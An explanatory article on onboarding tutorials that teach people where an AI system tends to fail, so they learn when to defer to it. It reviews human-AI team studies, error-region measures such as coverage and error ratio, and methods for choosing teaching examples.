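# Onboarding tutorials that show users where an AI fails

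## What the tutorial should teach, and why overall accuracy is not enough

An onboarding tutorial for an AI system is a short lesson that people take before they start working with it. Researchers who study how people and AI make decisions together have developed tutorials that show real cases on which the AI does well or badly, sometimes with a written rule for each kind of case. These tutorials should help people tell when to accept the AI's answer and when to rely on themselves. A much simpler alternative is to tell people only the AI's *overall accuracy*, the share of all cases it gets right. A tutorial is therefore worth the extra effort only if people make better decisions after it than they would with that one number.

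### The person who decides

The person sees a case, sees the AI's answer to it, and makes the final decision. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, use the example of a driver in bad visibility who gets advice from an AI about traffic lights. The driver can *defer*, which means letting the AI's answer stand as the driver's own, or can look at the road and answer without it. (A driver might also combine the two, but their method covers only the plain choice.)

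A tutorial is supposed to raise *team accuracy*, the accuracy of the final decisions a person makes with the AI's help. Team accuracy tends to fall when people defer to the AI when it is wrong (*overreliance*) or fail to defer when it is right (*underreliance*). Getting people to trust the AI more won't reliably raise team accuracy, because deferring more often reduces underreliance but increases overreliance.

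How often a person follows an AI does little to determine how accurate they are as a team. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and a person who follows it 66.7% of the time. If the person overrules exactly the wrong answers, team accuracy is 100%. If the person overrules only right answers, it is 33.3%. These figures assume there are two possible answers, so overruling a wrong one always produces the right one. In both cases, the person follows the AI at a rate that matches its accuracy, which might look like good calibration.

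People also come to a tutorial with habits about when to defer to the AI, called *prior reliance*. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) offers a reasonable first guess that people defer where they expect to be wrong themselves. The 2023 paper measures prior reliance from records of when people chose to use the AI's answer without any onboarding. Prior reliance matters because a lesson can help only where the habit is bad. If drivers already rightly ignore the AI in fog, a lesson about fog won't help them.

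An *error region* is a group of similar cases on which the AI is wrong much more often than usual. Night scenes with wet roads might be one for the traffic-light system. A tutorial shows people both error regions and regions where the AI is dependable, so that they can apply the distinction to new cases.

### What such a tutorial is easily confused with

Some tutorials teach the task itself. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, used a machine learning model to train people to tell deceptive texts from genuine ones. One participant, an English major, found that the training drew attention to nuances of language, while another could not see why the tutorial singled out certain words. Such training may well make people better at the task without teaching them anything about where the AI fails. It still indirectly affects when they should defer to the AI, because people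 who are good at the task have more to gain from answering themselves.

Unlike a tutorial, an explanation of a single answer appears with the answer at the moment of decision, as highlighted words or a paragraph of reasoning, for example. Mozannar and colleagues argued in 2021 that such explanations don't show people how to weigh the AI's evidence against their own and can't account for facts that only the person knows. Recent results partly fit this objection. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a task on which people got 24.6% right alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% right with AI support. Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the bare prediction made no significant difference to accuracy. People who saw explanations from a language model agreed with 84.2% of the AI's correct answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong ones. For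 people who saw predicted probabilities, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%. Misplaced trust may not explain all of the failures to recover, because people who can solve only a quarter of the problems will often notice that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

Some systems automatically choose which cases to hand to a human, an approach the research literature calls "learning to defer". Mozannar and colleagues concede in the 2023 paper that such a system would be the natural choice if the only aim were to send each case to whoever is more likely to be right. But there are legal and practical reasons to leave the choice with a person. Accountability rules may forbid a machine from making final decisions when the stakes are high. A doctor may know something about the patient that the AI was never given, or may notice that the AI has begun to fail in a way nobody saw in testing.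 One AI can also serve many experts, each of whom learns to use it according to their own strengths. However, people forget lessons and misjudge cases, and a worked example makes it possible to estimate how much that matters.

### Two regions, one AI

Suppose the cases fall into two regions. Region A holds 75% of them, and the AI is right on 95% of these. Region B holds the other 25%, and the AI is right on only 35% of these. The AI's overall accuracy is 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 35% = 80%. The person is right on 70% of cases in both regions, independently of whether the AI is right.

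Someone who knows only that the AI is right 80% of the time, and that they themselves are right roughly 70% of the time, should always defer to it. That yields 80% accuracy, and they can't do better because they can't tell from the overall figure which cases to treat differently. Following the AI on a random 80% of cases, to match its accuracy, does slightly worse. Someone who knows the regions defers on A and answers alone on B, which gives 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 70% = 88.75%.

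Real people will not sort cases perfectly. Say that someone spots 60% of the B cases, misses the rest, and wrongly flags 10% of the A cases as belonging to B. Team accuracy then comes to about 83.4%. Over 400 cases the errors look like this:

| What the person does | Errors in A (300 cases) | Errors in B (100 cases) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers alone | 90 | 30 | 70% |
| Defers on a random 80% | 30 | 58 | 78% |
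| Always defers | 15 | 65 | 80% |
| Spots 60% of B, wrongly flags 10% of A | 22.5 | 44 | 83.4% |
| Knows the regions perfectly | 15 | 30 | 88.75% |

More than half of the possible gain has gone, and the false alarms did more damage than one might expect from a rate of 10%. If *s* is the share of B cases the person spots and *f* the share of A cases the person wrongly flags, then team accuracy in percent is

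80 + 8.75*s* − 18.75*f*.

The 8.75 comes from gaining 35 points on a quarter of the cases, and the 18.75 from losing 25 points on the other three quarters. Because A is so much larger, wrongly flagging a given share of A loses more than twice as many points as correctly flagging the same share of B gains. A person who spots 60% of B but also flags more than 28% of A would have done better without being told about the regions.

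Even a person who knows the regions perfectly will sometimes underrely on the AI. The AI is right on 35 of the 100 B cases, and a person who answers alone will get about ten of those 35 wrong. Answering alone is still better, because the same person will correctly answer about 45 of the 65 cases the AI gets wrong. A perfect judge of single cases, who always picked the right answer when either the person or the AI had it, would reach 94% accuracy, but no rule about regions can achieve that.

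If the person is instead right on only 35% of B, the same as the AI, knowing the regions perfectly gives 80% accuracy, the same as blind deferring. The person with imperfect recognition drops to 78.1%, because false alarms in A still lower accuracy while hits in B no longer raise it. A tutorial that described the AI's weaknesses with complete accuracy would have made this person less accurate.

So the gain depends on three conditions. First, the regions have to exist. If the AI were right on 80% of every group of cases that anyone could pick out, there would be nothing to teach beyond the 80%. Second, the person has to be able to recognise the regions from what is visible at the moment of decision, without too many false alarms. Third, the person has to do better there than the AI. Searching for the AI's worst failures doesn't ensure this, because it will also turn up cases that are hard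 for everybody. Mozannar and colleagues therefore look for regions where human and AI performance differ, and measure the gain relative to prior reliance. By that standard, a region where the AI is right 75% of the time and people 90% is worth a lesson, even though the AI is usually right there.

### What people do with a stated accuracy figure

In the example, the person who knows only the overall figure acts on it sensibly. Experiments can test whether real people do. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to predict whether someone who had been on a speed date would want to see the other person again. For each of forty dates, the workers guessed, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their guess.

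The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, and the others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large earlier data set. Everyone saw the same forty predictions, so only the stated accuracy could account for differences between these groups. The researchers tracked how often people's final answers matched the model's, and how often people who had first disagreed with the model switched to its answer. Halfway through, each participant saw their own score so far and the model's, which was 80% for everyone.

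Before that screen, people followed the model more when they had read a higher stated accuracy. The increase came between 70% and 90%, and people who had read 60% or 70% behaved much like people who had read no figure. The effect was clear but modest. Stated accuracy accounted for 3.6% of the variation in agreement and 6.1% of the variation in switching, and after the screen those shares fell to 0.7% and 1.4%. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference in either half.

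Two further experiments varied how well people saw the model perform. In one, with 757 participants, the model scored either 55% or 100% on the first twenty dates. People who saw it score 100% still followed it more when its stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 60%, but stated accuracy had no significant effect on those who saw it score 55%. In the other, with 1,042 participants, the observed score changed how much people followed the model afterwards, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. With this wider gap, stated accuracy had a detectable effect even on people who had seen the model perform poorly, so experience does not necessarily cancel that effect.

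Yin and colleagues also looked at why trust changed. In the first experiment, people followed the model more after the halfway screen, even when its stated accuracy was 95% and they then saw it score 80%. This was probably because they compared the model with themselves, and only 3.4% of them had matched or beaten it. The comparison raised trust except when the model had a stated accuracy of 90% and then scored 55%. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests an easy addition to any onboarding, which is to have people try the task alone first so that they learn how good they are.

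Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, partly replicated the 2019 study with 1,224 participants on the same dating task, and also showed them the model's confidence in each prediction. Before people had seen any results, a stated confidence of 90% rather than 60% raised switching by 5.5 percentage points among those whose model later scored 55%. After they had seen results, the observed score had a larger effect on switching (0.75 standard deviations) than the stated confidence did (0.19), and high stated confidence led people to follow the model more only if the observed score was also high. The two studies share a task, a platform and an author, so this is weak evidence about other settings.

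Other studies found less consistent effects from stating an AI's accuracy. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) found that any stated accuracy, even 50%, raised trust in the machine in a deception-detection task. The effect almost vanished when they explained the 50% as a frequency, which suggests that many people take a percentage as an endorsement. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found no significant effect in a loan-approval task with 281 participants. People told that the system was 75% accurate got 55% of decisions right, and those given no accuracy figure got 54%. The system was right on seven of the ten cases, so anyone who copied it every time would have scored 70%. The researchers suspect that people overrated their own skill, though they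 did not test this directly.

That result complicates the comparison between a tutorial and a stated figure. In the worked example, team accuracy is 80% when people are given the figure, but in practice it may fall well short of that. A tutorial could then raise team accuracy by persuading people to defer more, without teaching them anything about regions, and a better-worded statement of the figure might have done the same.

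Mozannar and colleagues' 2021 paper supports its case for teaching by example with the finding that people's experience of a model soon outweighs its stated accuracy. This support is limited, because Yin's participants saw only a total score, with no feedback on single cases, and the study measured how often people followed the model without separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The experiments do show that a small sample of a model's performance can change how much people trust it overall. That is also a hazard, since an AI that is right 80% of the time will score 70% or less on about one in five batches of 20 cases. A tutorial full of failures is even less representative, and it might lead people to defer to the AI less everywhere, including in region A.

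One experiment comes closer to testing knowledge of regions against a single figure. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 people predicted incomes, most of them with help from a model that was right 80% of the time. One group learned the 80% figure at the start. Another also saw, beside every prediction, the model's accuracy on similar individuals. People did better with any information about the model's performance than with none. Accuracy on similar individuals helped them tell when to trust the model, but had only a slight advantage over the model's confidence scores. This was a hard test, because the researchers had chosen the cases so that the accuracy on similar individuals was misleadingly high for half of the model's mistakes. It was easy in another respect, because participants were shown the relevant accuracy for each case and didn't have to recognise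 a region unaided, as people must once a tutorial is over.

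## Checking whether the AI's errors can be taught

Building a tutorial involves finding the regions, describing them, choosing the cases and testing the lessons on people. Before starting, designers can check whether there are any regions to teach. For this they need cases with known right answers, the AI's answers to those cases, and a way to group the cases.

### Coverage and error ratio

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, proposed two measures for deciding which groups deserve a lesson. *Coverage* is the share of all the AI's errors that fall in the group. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. If W is the set of all cases the AI gets wrong, C the set of all cases it gets right, and G the group, then

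coverage = |G ∩ W| / |W|

error ratio = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|

where the bars count the cases in a set and ∩ picks out the cases that two sets share.

The error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, and it is easy to misread as an error rate. A ratio of *r* corresponds to an error rate of *r*/(1 + *r*), so a ratio of 0.5 means that a third of the answers are wrong, and a ratio of 1 means that half are.

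Coverage alone favours groups that are too broad to be useful. The traffic-light AI, for example, gets 80 of 400 cases wrong. Here, region B from the earlier example represents night scenes on wet roads.

| Group | Cases | AI wrong | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 400 | 80 | 100% | 0.25 |
| Any scene at night or in rain | 340 | 77 | 96% | 0.29 |
| Night scenes on wet roads | 100 | 65 | 81% | 1.86 |
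| Wet night scenes with a cracked signal lens | 5 | 4 | 5% | 4.00 |

Scenes at night or in rain contain nearly all of the AI's errors, but its error rate there is barely higher than in the whole set. If a driver who is right 70% of the time stopped deferring to the AI in all of those scenes, the driver would make about 102 errors where the AI makes 77, and team accuracy would fall from 80% to just under 74%. The AI nearly always fails in the cracked-lens group, but the group is so small that a driver who learned to handle it alone would avoid only two or three errors in 400 cases.

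How high the two numbers need to be depends on how much harm an error would do. Stringham and colleagues suggest that an error rate of one in four may seem too low to warn people about in ordinary work, but high enough in medical diagnosis. They advise agreeing on cutoffs with the people affected or testing the tutorial at several cutoffs. The second option could become very expensive because each cutoff needs its own evaluation.

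### Looking for groups in real data

An earlier tutorial about a language model had failed to raise team accuracy, possibly because the model's errors were too scattered to teach. To test this explanation, Stringham and colleagues grouped questions by their existing labels, so they didn't need an algorithm to discover the groups. They used MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted under 49 educational standards, such as solving linear equations in one variable. They also used the mathematics and health questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and grouped them by subject. They counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5.

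On MathCAMPS, OpenAI's GPT-4o had one such group, which contained 11.2% of its errors. The older GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which together contained 37.6%. Three Claude 3 models from Anthropic had between four and seven each. On MMLU, where the researchers looked only at GPT-3.5-turbo, every mathematics subject passed the cutoff. Two health subjects, including virology, also passed and together contained 36.7% of the health errors. Some labels in law, philosophy, physics and chemistry passed too, but none in history or biology did.

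The failed tutorial also concerned GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, so a lack of groups doesn't explain its failure. But even when there are groups to teach, users may not gain much from learning them. Someone who recognised every case in GPT-4o's one group, and answered them all correctly, would avoid only about one in nine of its errors. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the same person could avoid more than a third, but would have to remember five rules. Two research teams using the same data and cutoff could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether tutorials work, just because they picked different models. Stringham and colleagues went on to compare automatic methods of finding the groups and to run a user study.

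The result for MMLU mathematics is weaker than it looks. If every mathematics subject passes the cutoff, the subjects don't separate the model's good areas from its bad ones, and users learn only that it is poor at mathematics. That would help someone who also asks it about history, but someone who asks only about mathematics would learn about as much from its overall accuracy in mathematics. A fixed cutoff can't detect this problem, so it makes sense to compare each group's error ratio with the ratio across everything the person will use the AI for.

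Small groups can also pass by luck. If an AI is right on 80% of every kind of case, there is nothing to teach. But when a designer sorts its answers into 49 groups of 20, about four groups will reach an error ratio of 0.5 by chance. With 100 answers in each group, usually none will. Testing the groups on cases that weren't used to choose them will rule out most of those that passed by luck.

The test can also miss real groups. If no label passes, the errors may still fall into groups that the labels don't capture. The ratio is also undefined when the AI gets everything in a group wrong, because it then divides by zero. Stringham and colleagues left out one MathCAMPS standard with 0% accuracy because they worried that the outlier would skew the analysis, although a group on which the AI always fails would be the easiest to teach.

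Some AIs make many errors but with few patterns that a tutorial could teach. In their 2021 paper, Mozannar and colleagues examined a strong model for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. The model's answer matched the reference answer exactly on 68.8% of 6,947 questions. The researchers looked for weak spots in almost every way they could think of. Passage length, topic and the number of sentences a reader needed made no real difference. The model did worse on "why" questions, but these were rare. It also did worse on one cluster of questions because many of them asked what two people or things had "in common". Accuracy was clearly lower on another cluster too, but the researchers could see no theme in it.

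They concluded that the error regions were few and small, and ran their user study with a simulated AI instead of the real model. They sorted the questions into 11 topics, such as plants, soccer and politics, and made the AI always right on some topics and always wrong on the others. Because they knew the correct lesson, they could check whether people had learned it. But the study therefore tested teaching under conditions that the real model did not meet.

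### Whether newer models' errors still cluster

GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and the Claude 3 models are long superseded, so the counts above are weak evidence of what anyone would find today. Research from 2026 suggests that errors still cluster, though often in ways that a user couldn't recognise.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) compared the results of 18 models, including GPT-5.4 and a Claude Sonnet model, on 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks. It took the 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model had failed and grouped them mainly by which models failed them. This produced 25 groups and left 3% of the tasks ungrouped, compared with 45.2% when the same tasks were grouped only by the meaning of their text. Of the groups based on failures, 86.7% mixed tasks from different benchmarks, so general knowledge questions could be in the same group as programming exercises. More than half of the pass-or-fail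 records were missing, and Saban filled the gaps with each model's average, which may have created some of the grouping. Even if all the groups are real, a user would struggle to learn one whose tasks have nothing visible in common.

A similar problem affects *ErrorAtlas*, the catalogue of language-model errors in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026). It sorts errors by the skill the model failed to show, and under its sorting instructions a category such as "Factual Error" is preferable to "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge". A tutorial needs the opposite preference, because a user can see that a question is about anatomy but can't see in advance that the answer will contain a factual error. The catalogue's approach may well suit developers who want to repair a model.

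Other work has found groups that a user could recognise when typing a question. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) analysed experts' questions to a system that answers from scholarly papers. Questions about the future and questions involving many numbers accounted for a disproportionate share of the failures.

How much errors cluster also depends on the task. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) describes a program that learned recurring faults in the output of five small open models, such as assigning a new value to a variable declared constant. For one model, the three most useful patterns caught 75.5% of the summaries that leaked private data. For Google's Gemma 3, the top three caught 62.4% of the faulty outputs when the task was to write chemical structures, but none when it was to write TypeScript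 code. So a designer can't assume that a model whose errors cluster on one task will have errors that cluster on another. These particular patterns would not make good lessons anyway, because automatic checkers found all of the faults and could keep doing so.

### Simple and predictable error boundaries

Even if the groups exist and a user can see them, some may be much harder to learn than others. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this with a game in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk inspected objects on an assembly line for defects. For each object, an AI called Marvin gave a recommendation. The worker could accept it or press a "compute" button that supplied the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong, while computing earned nothing. The researchers chose the defective objects at random, so workers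 could score well only by learning when Marvin failed.

With these payments, accepting pays off on average only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time, so the best cutoff is an error ratio of 0.25. With Stringham's cutoff of 0.5, workers would have kept accepting in groups where they were losing money.

The researchers varied the *error boundary*, their term for the rule that separates the cases an AI gets wrong from those it gets right. Each version of the game had 25 workers. Workers earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of two features, such as red squares, than when it failed on either of two combinations, such as red squares and small circles. Their scores also tended to fall when the objects had more visible features, because workers had more possible rules to consider. When the number of features stayed the same, a more specific rule led to higher scores because Marvin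 failed on fewer objects.

Predictability mattered at least as much. In some versions, Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, and never on others. Workers still improved over time, and the share who chose the best action eventually reached 100%. In another version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and also on 15% of those that didn't, and the share stayed close to 50%. The payments may explain part of this. Accepting Marvin's answer on objects outside the rule was still the right policy, but it earned an average of one cent instead of four, because about one acceptance in seven cost the worker 16 cents. Workers who had correctly worked out the rule would also keep seeing apparent evidence against it.

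These results probably make learning look easier than it is, because Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, and some of those may have tried and failed to find the rule. But the workers also had no tutorial and learned only from wins and losses. One first noticed that Marvin failed on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and needed about 45 rounds to settle on small circles of any colour. A tutorial could have taught that worker the rule, but the random errors outside the rule would have remained and kept undermining the lesson afterwards.

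*Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared different patterns of AI error. An earlier exception is *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), in which researchers planted failures in the AI of a combat game. For example, the AI stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood such a rule were better at choosing when to use the AI, and they could also prevent the failure by luring enemies out of that quadrant. Coverage and error ratio don't capture the benefit of preventing a failure, since both rest on the assumption that the person can only accept the AI's answer or do without it.

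Both papers suggest that a less capable AI with simple, consistent failures may make a better partner than a more capable one that fails unpredictably. A designer who finds an AI's errors too complicated to teach could therefore look for a different AI before giving up on a tutorial.

### Where the person should answer instead

Coverage and error ratio describe only the AI, so they can't show whether the person would do any better in a region. If a group makes up a share *g* of all cases and has an error ratio of *r*, the AI is right on 1/(1 + *r*) of it. Let *p* be the person's own accuracy on the group. If the person would otherwise always defer, and recognises every case that belongs to the group, then answering alone changes team accuracy by

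*g* × (*p* − 1/(1 + *r*)).

For night scenes on wet roads, this is 0.25 × (70% − 35%), the same 8.75 points as before. At an error ratio of 0.5, the person has to be right more than two thirds of the time to gain anything.

Many people would fall short of that in MMLU mathematics, which includes abstract algebra. Someone who can only guess between four options will be right 25% of the time. They would do better answering alone than deferring to the AI only if its error ratio exceeded 3, which would mean the AI was doing worse than chance. A warning not to use the AI for algebra would lower this person's accuracy unless they could turn to a colleague or a textbook. Stringham and colleagues call it an open challenge to guide people who know they shouldn't rely on the AI but can't do the task themselves.

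People and AI may well find the same cases hard. *SciPredict* (2026) tested language models on predicting the results of scientific experiments. The models' accuracy tracked human experts' ratings of each prediction's difficulty and feasibility more closely than it tracked the models' own ratings. A tutorial could therefore easily describe the AI's errors as falling on "questions that experts find hard", but telling people to rely on themselves for those questions would quite possibly be bad advice.

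To check whether the AI's errors can be taught, a designer needs to know how well people do without the AI. Mozannar and colleagues label each case by comparing the person's expected error with the AI's, and recommend deferring to the AI whenever its expected error is no larger. Estimating the person's error requires answers from people like the eventual users, who should work on the same kind of cases without seeing the AI's answers. Only their error rates matter, not which wrong answers they gave. The designer also needs data on people's prior reliance on the AI.

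In a simulation, Mozannar and colleagues compared how much less teaching helps when each kind of data is missing. The simulated people were more accurate than the AI but deferred to it too often. Without any teaching, their accuracy was 16.7 points below the best that any rule for deferring could achieve. Thirty teaching examples, chosen with full information, reduced this gap to 6.4 points. The gap was 6.9 points without data on prior reliance and 13.5 without data on human errors, a loss of about two thirds of the benefit. These are averages over ten random set-ups, and the results varied a good deal. The order still makes sense, because a designer who doesn't know people's error rates may teach them to do the wrong thing, while one who doesn't know their habits may just teach some things they already do.

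The data on human errors don't need to be precise. In the same simulation, the estimated error rate for each group could be off by as much as 25 percentage points without a noticeable loss. About 16 human answers per group are enough for that precision. Finding out whether a person or an AI is more accurate takes many more answers when their accuracy is similar, but then the choice between them also matters less.

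A language model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so a single answer per question may hide a weakness. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) starts with five answers to each question and treats even that as a shallow test, since some failures appear only with more. The designer also needs to record what the person will be able to see when deciding. Bansal and colleagues point out that cases which differ for the AI may look identical to the person. An error region that depends on such a difference would look clear in the designer's data, but the AI would seem to the user to fail at random.

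## Choosing the teaching examples

A *teaching example* is a real case that the tutorial uses to represent a region. A designer may have thousands of cases to pick from, but a person will work through perhaps ten. The best ten depend on their purpose. Examples that accurately represent the cases, or show how the AI reaches its answers, may still do little to change when people defer to the AI.

### Simple ways to choose

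Designers can pick the examples by hand. Chandrasekaran and colleagues did this in a 2018 study, using seven examples for an AI that answers questions about images, according to Mozannar and colleagues. Hand-picking works only if the designer already knows where the AI fails, and the designer may favour striking failures over common ones.

Choosing examples at random avoids that bias but can miss an error region. If the region contains a quarter of all cases, ten random examples will miss it about 6% of the time. If it contains 5%, they will miss it about 60% of the time.

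Another option is to show typical cases. The designer turns each case into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents an image or text so that similar items lie close together. An algorithm such as *k-medoids* then sorts the cases into clusters and returns the most central case of each. This covers the whole range of cases but doesn't account for whether the user or the AI does better in each cluster, so some examples will probably come from clusters where people already make the right choice.

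Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, chose examples by the reasons behind the AI's answers. Their tool LIME explains a single prediction by listing the features that counted most for or against it, such as words in a text. If W*ᵢⱼ* is the weight of word *j* in the explanation of case *i*, the importance of the word is

I*ⱼ* = √(Σ*ᵢ* W*ᵢⱼ*)

and the value of a set of examples is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. Each word counts once, so a second example with the same explanation as the first adds nothing.

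In a test of this method, workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk judged which of two classifiers would better separate texts about Christianity from texts about atheism in the real world. One classifier scored 94.0% on the original test data but only 57.3% on new web pages, because it relied on accidental clues such as the word "Posting". The other scored 88.6% on the test data and 69.0% on the web pages. Workers saw explanations for six documents, and they identified the better classifier much more often when the algorithm had picked the documents than when the documents were chosen at random. The method suits this question well, since covering the important words is likely to expose the bad ones. But the workers were choosing between two models and did not have to decide when to defer to one of them.

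### Examples that teach the task

Lai, Liu and Tan tried the same selection method for the tutorials in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*. Their data were 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 by paid writers who had only imagined a stay. A simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word got 86.3% of the test reviews right. In the tutorial, people judged whether each of ten reviews was genuine. After each one, they saw the right answer, the classifier's answer and the ten words that had influenced the classifier most.

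One group saw random reviews, another saw reviews picked by Ribeiro and colleagues' method, and a third saw reviews chosen using spaced repetition, where a word counted only if it appeared in two examples at least three places apart. A fourth group read written guidelines, a fifth read the guidelines and saw the spaced examples, and a control group had no training. Each group had 80 people, who then judged 20 new reviews without help.

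Accuracy was about 60% after every kind of tutorial, with no significant differences between them. Only two tutorials, the one with random examples and the one with guidelines alone, led to significantly higher accuracy than no training. The researchers had predicted that selected examples would beat random ones, but the results didn't support this. With 80 people per group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of two or three percentage points.

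Interviews with 16 students suggest why the choice of examples mattered so little. Of the 12 who saw selected examples, seven relied on memorising words or matching patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive." All 12 were confused about why the highlighted words were linked to one label or the other.

In a second experiment, 480 people took a tutorial and then judged the reviews with varying amounts of help. Highlights that showed which answer each word supported raised accuracy to about 70%. Some people also saw the classifier's answers and read that it was about 86% accurate, but they relied on it too little and scored well below what they would have by copying it.

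These tutorials taught the task through the model, so we can't tell from them whether careful selection helps people learn when to defer. They also never showed the classifier failing. The researchers drew the ten examples from its training data, where it was even more accurate than on new reviews, and it happened to get them all right. A designer can avoid this by drawing examples from data the AI has not seen, which Mozannar and colleagues require in their method.

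### A model of the learner

To choose examples that change decisions, a designer needs some idea of how people will learn from them. *Machine teaching* starts from an explicit model of the learner and looks for the examples that teach that learner best. In *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014) modelled learners as people who switch at random between possible rules in response to feedback. Their algorithm for choosing examples worked on simulated learners and on Mechanical Turk workers in three image-labelling tasks. It taught people how to classify images rather than when to trust an AI.

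Mozannar and colleagues applied the same approach to deferring in their 2021 paper. Their learner starts with existing habits of relying on the AI. When a new case is similar enough to any of the teaching examples, the learner recalls those examples and does what they taught. Otherwise, the learner follows the existing habits.

In symbols, K(*z*, *zᵢ*) is the similarity between a new case *z* and teaching example *zᵢ*, and γ*ᵢ* is the minimum similarity at which the example applies. B(*z*) is the set of teaching examples for which K(*z*, *zᵢ*) > γ*ᵢ*. The learner's decision is then

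- the vote of the examples in B(*z*), if it contains any
- g₀(*z*), the learner's prior reliance, if B(*z*) is empty.

When several examples apply, more similar ones get more weight in the vote. The researchers call γ*ᵢ* the example's radius, but it is a minimum similarity rather than a distance, so a higher γ*ᵢ* means a smaller region.

This is a version of the *nearest-neighbour rule*, a standard machine learning method that treats each new case like the most similar stored ones. The researchers chose it because studies in cognitive science suggest that people often decide by recalling similar experiences. The ordinary rule has no radius, so a learner who had seen a single example would apply its lesson to everything. In one simulation, a learner without a radius or prior reliance did poorly with fewer than six examples and caught up after that.

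Another assumption of the model is that people's own skill at the task stays fixed during the tutorial. This is plausible for experienced doctors, but not for Lai's participants, because the tutorial was supposed to improve their skill. The designer also needs a measure of similarity that matches what people notice. Embeddings are the convenient substitute, but an embedding might place two road scenes close together because of a texture that no driver would notice.

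### Picking an example and its radius

The method starts from the best decision for each case, based on the person's expected error and the AI's. It then builds the set of examples one at a time:

1. Take a case that is not yet in the tutorial and a possible radius around it.
2. Simulate the learner with this example added, and count the resulting errors over all the cases.
3. Repeat this for every remaining case and every radius, and keep the pair that leaves the fewest errors.
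4. Start again with that example in place, until the tutorial is long enough.

An algorithm like this is called *greedy* because it always takes the best next step without accounting for later steps. The search is finite because it only needs to try radii equal to the similarities between the example and the other cases.

The designer also sets a consistency requirement, α, which is the minimum share of cases in a region that must have the same best decision as the teaching example. If α = 1, the region has to stop before the first case whose best decision is the opposite. If α = 0, any radius is allowed, and a region may include cases for which its lesson is wrong as long as total errors fall. Raising α tends to make regions smaller, so a tutorial may need more examples to cover the same cases, but the regions are probably easier for a person to understand.

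Two more cases mark the edge of each region. One is the case inside the region that is least similar to the teaching example, and the other is the case outside it that is most similar. Under strict consistency, the two cases require opposite decisions, so seeing them together should show the learner where the lesson stops applying.

In the paper's illustration, the teaching example is a question about which of two plant genera is native to more continents, and the AI gets it wrong. The AI also gets the case just inside the region's edge wrong, which is about citric acid in clementines. It gets the case just outside right, which is about an aquifer in Nebraska. The accompanying sample lesson is that the AI is "bad at chemistry and flowers". But the region was about plants, and the chemistry seems to have come from the clementine question. Edge cases are by design the least typical members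 of their region, so people who treat them as typical may learn the wrong rule.

### A toy case

Suppose there are ten cases in two clusters. Cluster A has six cases; the AI gets all six right and the person gets two right. Cluster B has four cases; the AI gets none right and the person gets three right. The person's best rule is to defer to the AI on A and answer alone on B, which leaves one error. Assume that a learner who sees an example from a cluster applies its lesson to exactly that cluster.

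| Prior reliance | Errors with no example | Errors after one A example | Errors after one B example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never defers | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Always defers | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Someone who never defers to the AI makes four errors in A and one in B. Showing them an example from A, where the AI succeeds, cuts their total from five to one. An example of the AI failing in B would not help them, because they already ignore the AI there. Someone who always defers makes four errors, all in B, so they need the B example. The best example therefore depends on the learner's mistaken habit, and may well be one where the AI succeeds.

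A designer who looks only at the AI could choose an example that helps only one of the two people. Searching for the AI's failures would produce the B example, which doesn't help the person who never defers, while picking a typical case from the largest cluster would produce the A example, which doesn't help the person who always defers. If there is room for two examples, using one from each cluster would help both people.

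Telling users the AI's overall accuracy also affects which example is best. Here the AI is right 60% of the time and the person 50%, so someone who knows only those two figures should always defer to the AI. If the tutorial opens with these figures, its designer should probably choose examples for people who defer too much, even if those people ignored the AI before.

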